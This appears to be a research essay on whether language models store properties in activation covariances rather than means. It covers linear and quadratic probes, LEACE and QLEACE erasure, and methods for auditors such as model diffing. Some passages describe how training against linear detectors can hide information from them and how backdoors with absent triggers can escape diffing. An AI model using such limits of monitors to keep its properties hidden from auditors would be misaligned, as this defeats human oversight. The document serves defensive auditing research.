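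There are more ordinary explanations. Oldfield and colleagues say they scaled the activations, but not whether they centred them. Without centring, a coordinate with average m and deviation z from that average contributes (m + z)² = m² + 2mz + z², and the 2mz term lets the probe use a difference in means. The printed formula may also leave out terms, as their formulas for the neural networks do. Rerunning the probe on centred activations, with no linear term, would settle the question.

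Zhu and Khalili also compared probes on harmful requests from three safety benchmarks and harmless instructions from a general dataset. The linear probe was 92.9% accurate, while quadratic probes of rank 1, 2 and 4 reached 88.9%, 91.7% and 94.7%. The linear probe had the highest AUROC, 0.997, against 0.980 to 0.996 for the quadratic probes. For two normal classes with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.997 corresponds to an accuracy of about 97%. A badly placed cut-off therefore probably explains why the linear probe was less accurate than the rank-4 probe.

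Lee and Kondor found no meaningful gain from adding quadratic terms to a linear probe for grammatical number. On Pythia-70m, balanced accuracy was 0.919 for the linear probe, 0.920 with the squares of the coordinates added, and 0.917 with all the pairwise products added as well. They also tested five properties that involve interactions between grammatical features, which they picked because they expected the interactions to matter. In the 29-dimensional space built from their grammatical probes, average AUROC rose modestly, from 0.969 for the linear probe to 0.985 for the full quadratic probe.

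When classes are not Gaussian, a quadratic probe can outperform a linear one even if the classes have equal covariance matrices. A quadratic probe's advantage therefore does not by itself show that covariances carry the extra information.

### Accurate linear probes leave little to gain

A small gain in accuracy over a linear probe doesn't show that the covariances are uninformative. Suppose two equally common classes have the same mean along one direction, but standard deviations of 1 and 3. A rule that classifies points by their distance from that mean is 74% accurate. Now add an independent direction in which both classes have a standard deviation of 1 but their means are 4 apart. A linear probe on that direction is 97.7% accurate, and the best rule that uses both directions is 98.3% accurate, so the difference in spread adds only 0.6 percentage points.

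If the means are only 1 apart, the linear probe is 69% accurate and the best combined rule is 79% accurate. Harmful prompts, which linear probes already detect well, are therefore a poor test of the middling claim, and concepts that linear probes detect badly are a better one.

Hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, are one such concept. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probes with a kernel method, which predicts a label from an activation's similarity to each training example. Their version also learns which directions matter and gives them more weight when measuring similarity. It can fit boundaries of almost any shape, so it should be able to use a difference in covariance, although it may need more data than a quadratic probe.

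These are the accuracies on four hallucination tests, using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 92.0% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 57.8% | 63.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild (six categories) | 68.6% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

On FAVA there was plenty of room for improvement, but the kernel method gained only 1.3 points over linear regression, less than the variation between random splits of the data. The 1.6-point gain on HaluEval-Wild was also within the noise.

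The kernel method's 3.4-point gain on general HaluEval is too large to be noise. This test measured how well directions learned from question answering transfer. But linear and logistic regression, which both produce linear probes, differ by 7.6 points on the same test, so how researchers train a linear probe can matter more than whether the probe is linear. The kernel method's advantage also disappeared when Beaglehole and colleagues combined all the layers, with linear regression reaching 84.0% and the kernel method 83.7%. Information that is hard to read linearly at one layer may be easy to read at another, which fits with the way layers convert covariance differences into mean differences.

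Some of the best evidence for the middling claim comes from steering. A quadratic probe with score xᵀWx + w·x + b gives a steering direction of 2Wx + w, which depends on the activation x. Zhu and Khalili used such a probe to make Llama-2-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each method by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a model could not score well by evading the questions. Quadratic steering scored 20.4, compared with 13.3 for a linear probe's direction and 18.8 for the difference in means.

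They then replaced the changing direction with its average over the training activations, and the score fell to 13.5. The advantage therefore came from W. If both classes are Gaussian, the ideal W is nonzero only if their covariances differ. But real activations may not be Gaussian, and Zhu and Khalili fitted W by logistic loss, so W may reflect other differences in the shapes of the distributions. The advantage was also smaller on a multiple-choice version of the test, where the changing direction gave 35.4% correct answers and both fixed directions gave 33.8%, with uncertainties of 1.3 to 1.8 points.

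### What remains after linear erasure

Another way to look for information beyond the means is to equalise the means and then train a nonlinear classifier. Belrose and colleagues' LEACE method equalises the means with the smallest possible edit to the activations. It rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, removes the directions correlated with the label, and undoes the rescaling.

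They applied it to BERT's last-layer activations for short biographies labelled by gender and profession. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They did not try nonlinear classifiers on gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues did in their experiment with word embeddings, and a small neural network still predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy.

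That figure does not measure how much gender information the covariances hold. Besides the problem of higher-order structure, the edit itself can turn a property encoded purely in the mean into one that only a nonlinear classifier can detect.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men. Among the women, 80% are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for the men. Each activation has two coordinates: p is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and g is +1 for women and −1 for men. A linear probe can predict gender perfectly from g, so the covariances add no further information about gender.

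The covariance of p with g is 0.6, because p averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. LEACE therefore leaves a single coordinate,

r = p − 0.6g

which takes four values:

| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.4 (80% of women) | −1.6 (20%) |
| Man | 1.6 (20% of men) | −0.4 (80%) |

Both genders now have mean 0, as LEACE guarantees. Both also have variance 0.64, so a quadratic probe cannot beat a constant guess under a convex loss. But all four values differ, so a flexible classifier can recover gender perfectly. The two distributions are mirror images and first differ in their third moments, the averages of r³. A nonlinear classifier can therefore succeed after erasure even if there was no covariance coding before or after the edit.

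The biographies show signs of a similar effect. Belrose and colleagues measured bias as the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified women's professions and men's. The typical gap was 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. Women and men can have equal means overall but different means within a profession. In the example above, male nurses are at 1.6 and female nurses at 0.4, so a noisy classifier would identify male nurses more reliably.

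To isolate the contribution of covariance, a researcher could equalise the means, measure nonlinear recovery, then equalise the covariances too and measure recovery again. The drop in recovery would estimate how much the classifier had relied on covariances, and in the example it would be zero. Neither the biography experiment nor the word-embedding one includes the covariance step. Quirke and Belrose equalised both means and covariances, but in the data used to train networks rather than in hidden activations.

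Erasing nonlinear information in general is difficult. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier findings that edits designed to defeat classifiers using one kernel often did not defeat those using others. They conjecture that no practical edit can defeat every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could store a property in encrypted form.

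### No confirmed case of equal means

The strong claim would have support if a linear probe for some natural property in an ordinarily trained language model scored at chance on new data while a quadratic probe scored well on the same activations. None of the comparisons above shows a gap close to that size. Even on FAVA, where the linear probes are weakest, the kernel method scores barely higher.

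The clear examples of this encoding are artificial. BlueDot most likely built its country encoding deliberately, and Lee and Kondor's exclusive-ors do not show how Pythia itself stores such combinations.

The nearest natural case may be a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which Belrose and colleagues cite as an example of linear encoding. When researchers first tried to read whether each square held a black or a white disc, linear probes did much worse than small neural networks. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes work well if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move instead of by colour.

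In Othello, a disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, up to a change of sign. If the network represents turn linearly, as well as ownership, a quadratic probe could recover colour from the product of the two. This is close to covariance coding in a network that nobody trained to hide anything. But the original comparison used neural networks as probes rather than quadratic ones, and the network learned from game records, not human language. Whether a property counts as covariance-coded can also depend on how a researcher defines the property.

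The strong claim is probably rarely true, because class means at width 4,096 are equal only if they agree in all 4,096 coordinates. In practice the means can differ slightly, since a probe can't use a tiny difference, but something still has to keep the difference small in every direction. Symmetry can do this, as in a balanced exclusive-or, and so can training against a linear probe, but most properties involve neither.

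Language models also depend heavily on at least one mean-coded property. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to equalise the mean activations for different parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, at the input to every transformer block. They measured the effect on next-token prediction in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed |
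|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

After the edit, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66. LEACE leaves most differences in covariance in place, so if the models had a second copy of part of speech in their covariances, it was not enough to replace the one in the means. The test covers only one property, and it is harsh because the models were not trained to adapt to the edit. Some of the drop in performance may also come from damage to other features.

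Belrose and colleagues leave open what would happen if a network were trained with such edits from the start. Gradient descent might encode the forbidden property in a completely nonlinear way. The retrained versions of BlueDot's classifier suggest that this can happen, at least in small networks explicitly penalized for making the property linearly readable.

### Do researchers only study what linear probes find?

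The lack of examples could reflect how researchers look for them. The standard tools are linear probes and differences in means, which give the same chance-level results for a property encoded only in covariance as for one that is absent. A researcher who gets such a result is likely to conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept, and may not publish it. Most well-known concepts would then be mean-coded, even if many others were not.

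The network trained on Othello moves is a mild example. Disc colour was the obvious property to probe for, but linear probes worked only when they were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. The network then became known for its linear representation of the board.

Many studies choose their concepts before running any probe, which reduces the risk of selecting only concepts that linear probes can detect. Lee and Kondor took their grammatical categories from an existing annotation scheme, and Beaglehole and colleagues used established benchmarks. Lee and Kondor also trained linear probes for five safety-related concepts on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with AUROCs of 0.976 for toxicity, 0.975 for sentiment, 0.974 for jailbreaks, 0.890 for content that breaks moderation rules and 0.791 for harmful content. If covariance coding were common, surveys like these should regularly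 find concepts on which linear probes perform no better than chance.

This is a good argument against covariance coding being the usual case, but not enough to show that such coding is very rare. If 20 independent concepts all turned out to be linearly readable, the true share of covariance-coded concepts could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The concepts in these studies also aren't independent, since toxicity, harmful content and moderation overlap heavily.

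Benchmarks also favour mean coding because texts in different classes often contain different words. Lee and Kondor trained a classifier on word and phrase frequencies alone that detected jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.981. Every jailbreak in their test set contained at least one of the 50 most predictive words. Texts that differ this much in vocabulary will almost certainly differ in their mean activations, whatever else the model represents about them.

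Vocabulary is only part of the explanation, however. Lee and Kondor also built a test set in which toxic and harmless messages used similar words. The word-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.706, while that of a linear probe transferred from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B fell only from 0.951 to 0.852. A substantial difference in means remained after they removed most of the vocabulary cues.

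A more serious limitation is that surveys cover only concepts that people have labelled. These tend to be visible in the text and useful for predicting what comes next, and a network usually has to convert information that affects its average output into a difference in means by its final layer. Intermediate results in the network's computation need not be visible in the text or useful for predicting what comes next. Most are unlabelled, so the surveys provide little evidence of how often they are encoded in covariance.

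## How an auditor would look for such a property

The right test depends on what the auditor has. An auditor with labelled examples of a suspected property can train probes for it. An auditor with only a set of trusted inputs can check whether new inputs look different. An auditor with two versions of a model and no particular property in mind can compare their activations on the same prompts. It makes sense to look for a difference in means first, because finding one takes less data and most known properties have one.

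### Tokens or whole prompts

An auditor with labelled prompts first has to decide whether one example is a token or a whole prompt. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations across all of a prompt's tokens, which can hide a covariance-coded property. Suppose each prompt has 40 tokens, whose activations along some direction vary independently around the prompt's own centre, with variance 1 in class A and 9 in class B. The centres also vary between prompts, with variance 1 in both classes. The averaged activations then have variances of 1.025 and 1.225, which are hard to tell apart. But the variance across a single prompt's tokens is close to either 1 or 9, so it identifies the class almost every time.

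Averaging activations over each prompt's tokens helps if the property shifts all of those tokens together, up in some prompts and down in others, because it reduces the noise from individual tokens. An auditor who doesn't know whether the property behaves this way can try both individual tokens and prompt averages, and count them as two tests.

Tokens from one prompt are not independent examples, so the auditor should keep them all on the same side of the split between training and test data, and shuffle labels by prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) leaves out the first three tokens when it measures the typical length of activations, because their activations are often unnaturally long. A few such tokens could dominate a covariance matrix, so they need special care.

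### From a linear probe to a quadratic one

The auditor starts with a linear probe and measures its AUROC on held-out prompts. With 500 test prompts per class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.018, so anything between 0.46 and 0.54 is consistent with chance. A clearly higher value means the property is at least partly encoded in the mean, and a linear probe may be all the auditor needs.

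If the linear probe performs at chance, the auditor next tests a low-rank quadratic probe on the same held-out prompts. The auditor subtracts the training mean from the activations, freezes the linear probe and trains the squared terms on top of it, so that any gain comes from those terms. The auditor should use a separate validation set to choose the rank and the penalty on large weights.

An auditor can get a baseline by running both kinds of probe on properties known to be mean-coded. *one axis and two features* reports that in the BlueDot network, the AUROCs of the linear and nonlinear probes differ by at most 0.001 for every feature except country. If the quadratic probe fails too, a test of the whole covariance matrix, such as Li and Chen's, may still find a difference that involves too many directions for a low-rank probe to detect.

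### Shuffled labels and matched texts

The auditor shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of rank, to see what scores chance alone can produce. Shuffling does not reveal whether the probe succeeds by memorising something irrelevant, such as which words appear in each class. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests for this with control labels, which are assigned at random to each distinct word and stay the same wherever the word appears. A probe that memorises words can therefore predict the control labels well even on the test set. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the control labels.

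*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to token position. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can score above chance on the control only by using position. The paper's main probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they relied on more than position.

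Even a signal that passes these controls may come from the choice of texts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined linear probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary users' prompts. Such probes have been used as evidence that a model can tell when it is being tested. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the users' prompts 113. To control for this difference, Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of both kinds of prompt from each bin. This matches the spread of lengths as well as their average, which is essential when the suspected signal is itself a difference in spread.

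Matching prompts on length did not stop the probe from relying on format. When Devbunova rewrote users' prompts in the format of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training it on tests and users' prompts in both formats cut this to 7.2%.

A quadratic probe can pick up the same irrelevant cues, and it can also respond to one class having more varied texts. The auditor should therefore match the classes on length, topic and format, then rerun both probes, including the linear one, because matching can change the class means. If exact matching would leave too few prompts, the auditor can shuffle within groups instead. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for tokens, grouping them by frequency, length and several other features.

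### Leading directions and later layers

If the signal remains, the auditor computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the quadratic probe's weight matrix. The auditor can then plot the two classes along each leading eigenvector, measure the ratio of their variances again on new prompts, and read the prompts at both ends and in the middle. Comparing a direction with linear probes for known features may show what it represents, as it did for the food axis. A direction that correlates with prompt length suggests the matching was incomplete. If the classes have the same covariance matrix within these directions, the probe has found some other difference in the shape of their distributions.

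Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, as is usual, can distort these directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that converting a linear probe's weights back to the original coordinates requires a second division by the standard deviations. Activations may hardly vary along the resulting direction. The distortion can be greater for a quadratic weight, which is divided by two standard deviations.

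The auditor then runs the linear probe at later layers. A network usually has to convert a property it uses into a difference in means before the output, so a linear signal that first appears at a later layer suggests that the network uses the property, though the signal could also come from a separate copy of the property. Training against a linear detector can move information out of the means and into the covariances. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that after such training in an image model, linear detectors worked again within two layers.

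### Correcting for many layers

Searching through many layers makes a false positive likely. If a model had 32 independent layers and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, at least one layer would pass by chance 81% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 32, which gives 0.0016. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 639 shuffles. With 20 shuffles, as in *Learning to Read Out*, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to pass the corrected threshold for even two layers. The paper uses these shuffles only as a check for confounds.

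This correction is too strict for neighbouring layers, whose activations are similar. A better method is to shuffle the labels once, train a probe on them at every layer, and record only the best AUROC. The auditor repeats this many times, then compares the best AUROC from the real labels with the recorded values. The same procedure also works for a search over ranks or units.

Alternatively, the auditor can use validation data to choose one layer and test only that one. Several layers often perform equally well, so the auditor needs a rule for choosing among them. Jiang takes the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

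### What the labelled tests can establish

If the linear probe performs at chance, the quadratic probe works, and the covariance difference remains after matching, the auditor can conclude that this layer encodes the property in its covariances for texts like those tested. These results don't show whether the model uses the property.

If both probes fail, any difference is probably too small for them to detect. To test their sensitivity, the auditor can plant a difference, for example by multiplying class B's deviations from its mean along a random direction by 1.5, and check whether the procedure finds it. Both probes would also miss a property stored only in third or higher moments, such as a balanced three-way exclusive-or. A small neural network can check for some of these, given enough data. None of the probes can detect a signal at token positions the auditor did not sample.

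### Only a trusted reference set

An auditor who has no examples of the property should first measure the Mahalanobis distance of new activations from the reference mean. The auditor should flag unusually small distances as well as large ones, and set both cut-offs using trusted inputs left out of the fit. If the new inputs come in a batch, comparing the covariance matrix of their activations with that of the reference set can reveal changes in correlation that leave the average distance unchanged.

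Access to a batch helped on EleutherAI's quirky Mistral models. Quantum entropy, which also uses the batch's covariance, did better there than the Mahalanobis distance.

A positive result means only that the new inputs differ from the reference set, and the cause may be harmless. On questions about city populations, EleutherAI found one direction at layer 16 that separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, and another that separated the easy reference questions from harder ones that the model answered in the same normal way. No method worked consistently on a set of science questions where the answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy reference questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard test questions. The auditor therefore has to read the flagged inputs before drawing a conclusion, and then collect more trusted inputs that share their harmless features.

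A negative result is weak evidence that the property is absent, especially if the property is rare. Suppose 1% of a batch has a standard deviation of 3 along some direction, while the rest of the batch and the reference set have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the whole batch is 1.08, compared with 1 for the reference set. Detecting that increase with 80% power takes roughly 3,000 inputs, even if the auditor knows the direction and has a much larger reference set. A property that the reference set already contains may not show up.

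### Two versions of a model

When one model is a fine-tuned version of another, the auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's on the same token of the same prompt, a comparison researchers call model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an existing method that averages these differences over the first few tokens of generic text.

Averaging can miss a change. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.3 to the activation along some direction on half the prompts and subtracts 0.3 on the other half, so the average difference is zero. If the original activations have variance 1 along that direction and the change is unrelated to them, the variance rises only to 1.09. The differences between the original and fine-tuned activations on each prompt have a variance of 0.09 along that direction and, in the ideal case, zero along all others. The auditor should therefore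 first find the principal components of these differences. If the auditor does not subtract the average difference beforehand, this test also detects changes in the mean.

Almost any fine-tuning changes the activations a little, so a statistically significant difference means little. A better baseline is another copy of the original model, fine-tuned for equally long on harmless data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a challenge for model diffing. One remedy it describes uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. Researchers train the autoencoder in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately.

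*Watch the Weights* finds the directions that the change in a layer's weights writes most strongly into the residual stream. Because it does not average activations, opposite changes on different prompts do not cancel. On some models with backdoors, which misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two model versions' scores for every possible next token, which can show whether a change in activations also affects the output.

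A positive result gives the auditor a direction but doesn't identify the property. The auditor can read the prompts at both ends of that direction to form a hypothesis, then collect labelled examples and test the hypothesis with probes. A negative result applies only to the prompts used. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor might not change any activation. The method also can't detect a property that both versions share, even if it is harmful.

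### Testing whether the model uses the signal

To learn whether a model uses information that a probe has found, the auditor has to edit the activations and see whether the output changes. The usual edit removes the probe's direction, but Jiang showed that this often leaves the information in place. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd, removed a linear probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked.

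Removing a single direction can therefore mislead in two ways. On a bracket-counting task, one network lost almost a third of its accuracy, although the bracket count was still readable. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9%, as if they did not need the information. Jiang then removed one direction after another until new linear probes failed or 100 directions were gone. On these two tasks, nine of the ten networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

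For a covariance-coded property, the auditor should train new linear and quadratic probes after the edit. Jiang's method removes only linearly readable information and does not address information that only a nonlinear probe can read.

Removing a direction is also a poor edit for this kind of property, because setting every activation's position along it to the average encodes every input as the narrower class. This happened in the BlueDot network. Swapping positions between random inputs avoids the problem, since it keeps the overall distribution and breaks only the link with the label. On BlueDot's food axis, the auditor could swap only the distances from the centre and keep each text on its side of the centre, which would leave food readable.

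An auditor can also edit one class's activations to have the mean and covariance of the other's. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives an edit that does this while changing the activations as little as possible. If both classes have a mean of zero and their standard deviations are 1 and 3, the edit multiplies class A's values by 3. For the earlier pair of classes with correlations of −0.8 and +0.8, it stretches class A threefold along one diagonal and shrinks it to a third along the other. If the model's outputs for class A then resemble its outputs for class B, and random edits of the same size have no such effect, the covariance difference influences the output.

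A failed edit is weaker evidence, because the best layer for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. Jiang fine-tuned a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to count brackets. The linear probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30.2 percentage points. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probing and steering also work best with different directions, even when both use matched texts.

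### Steering that adapts to each activation

In Zhu and Khalili's truthfulness experiment, steering that adapted to each activation scored 20.43 on truthful and informative answers. Steering with a fixed direction from the same probe scored 13.47, and steering with the difference in means scored 18.82.

The adaptive and frozen versions have the same average direction on the training data, so the 7-point gap shows that letting the steering vector vary with the activation helped.

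The result does not show that truthfulness is covariance-coded. For a purely covariance-coded property, with centred activations and a well-fitted probe, both the frozen direction and the difference in means would be zero, so only adaptive steering could have any effect. In the experiment, the difference in means came within 1.6 points of adaptive steering, but the comparison does not include a score for the unsteered model, so we can't tell how much of the 18.82 is due to steering.

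It is also unclear why adaptive steering helped. The vector 2Wx + w changes in length as well as direction with x, so adaptive steering pushes some activations harder than others. Steering in a fixed direction with the same varying lengths would separate the two effects. Training W on shuffled labels would test whether W has to contain real information about truthfulness. Even with these controls, the experiment would show that the edit can change the model's answers, but not that the model normally relies on the covariances.

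Zhu and Khalili chose each method's strength by its score on a multiple-choice test. At those strengths, adaptive steering had a larger side effect on ordinary text, with a loss of 2.41 against 2.17 for the difference in means. On Gemma-3-12B, adaptive steering scored 20.68 against 16.36 for the difference in means, with a slightly lower loss, so its advantage holds on more than one model. They tested the frozen direction only on Llama.

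### QLEACE and backfiring

LEACE equalises only the class means, so it changes nothing when a property is encoded purely in the covariance. QLEACE, which Quirke and Belrose derived, equalises the covariance matrices too. It applies a different linear map and shift to each class, chosen to change the data as little as possible overall. For two equally common classes in one dimension, the new shared standard deviation is the average of the old ones. If class A has a standard deviation of 1 and class B has 3, the shared value is 2, so QLEACE doubles class A's deviations from its mean and multiplies class B's by 2/3. If both classes are normally distributed, their distributions are then identical, and no classifier can separate them.

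On other data, QLEACE can make the class easier to predict. Suppose a coordinate is always −1, 0 or 1, with both signs equally likely, and is nonzero for 1/4 of class A and 9/16 of class B. The standard deviations are 1/2 and 3/4, and the best classifier is right 66% of the time. QLEACE moves the nonzero values to ±1.25 in class A and ±0.83 in class B. The means and variances now match, but the size of any nonzero value identifies its class, so the best accuracy rises to 78%. The classes differ in their fourth moments, but a quadratic probe cannot use this difference to achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess.

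Pixels have a similar problem because their values lie in a fixed range, and each class's map distorts that range differently. Quirke and Belrose call it backfiring when a network learns to use such traces and reaches a lower loss than on unedited data.

They trained image classifiers on edited versions of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFARNet, and photographs of house numbers. To measure how hard the data were to learn, they plotted validation loss against the amount of training data and took the area under the curve, so a higher number means slower learning. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with normalised pixels:

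| Network | No edit | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free version | Gradient-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 | 9.29 |

QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks and much easier for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. It slowed early learning in ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer for images, more than any other edit. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss fell sharply and ended below its level on unedited images. Swin's total loss over training is still high because of its slow start. QLEACE can backfire on simple networks too, as it did on all the two- and three-layer feedforward networks trained on CIFARNet.

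The label-free version applies the same edit to every image, so it can't add label information. After LEACE, it removes the directions in which some class's covariance differs most from the average, but some of the covariance differences remain. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone did. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions helps training the way data augmentation does, but a follow-up test was inconclusive. The gradient-based version adjusts the images themselves until the means and covariances nearly match. It did not backfire, but it produces no edit that an auditor could apply to new inputs. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all of these quadratic methods.

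An auditor would instead apply QLEACE to the hidden activations of a finished model. That model has not had a chance to learn the traces of the edit, so backfiring should matter less for its output. If QLEACE changes the output and random edits of the same size do not, the model probably uses the covariances. A new nonlinear probe trained on the edited activations could still learn the traces. If it does better than a probe trained on the original activations, the edit has probably added information.

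*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that other nonlinear erasure methods offer only limited guarantees of complete removal, so they are no safer than QLEACE. QLEACE also needs invertible covariance matrices. At width 4,096, an auditor with a few thousand examples would have to restrict QLEACE to the leading directions of the quadratic probe, and the model could still use a copy of the property stored elsewhere.
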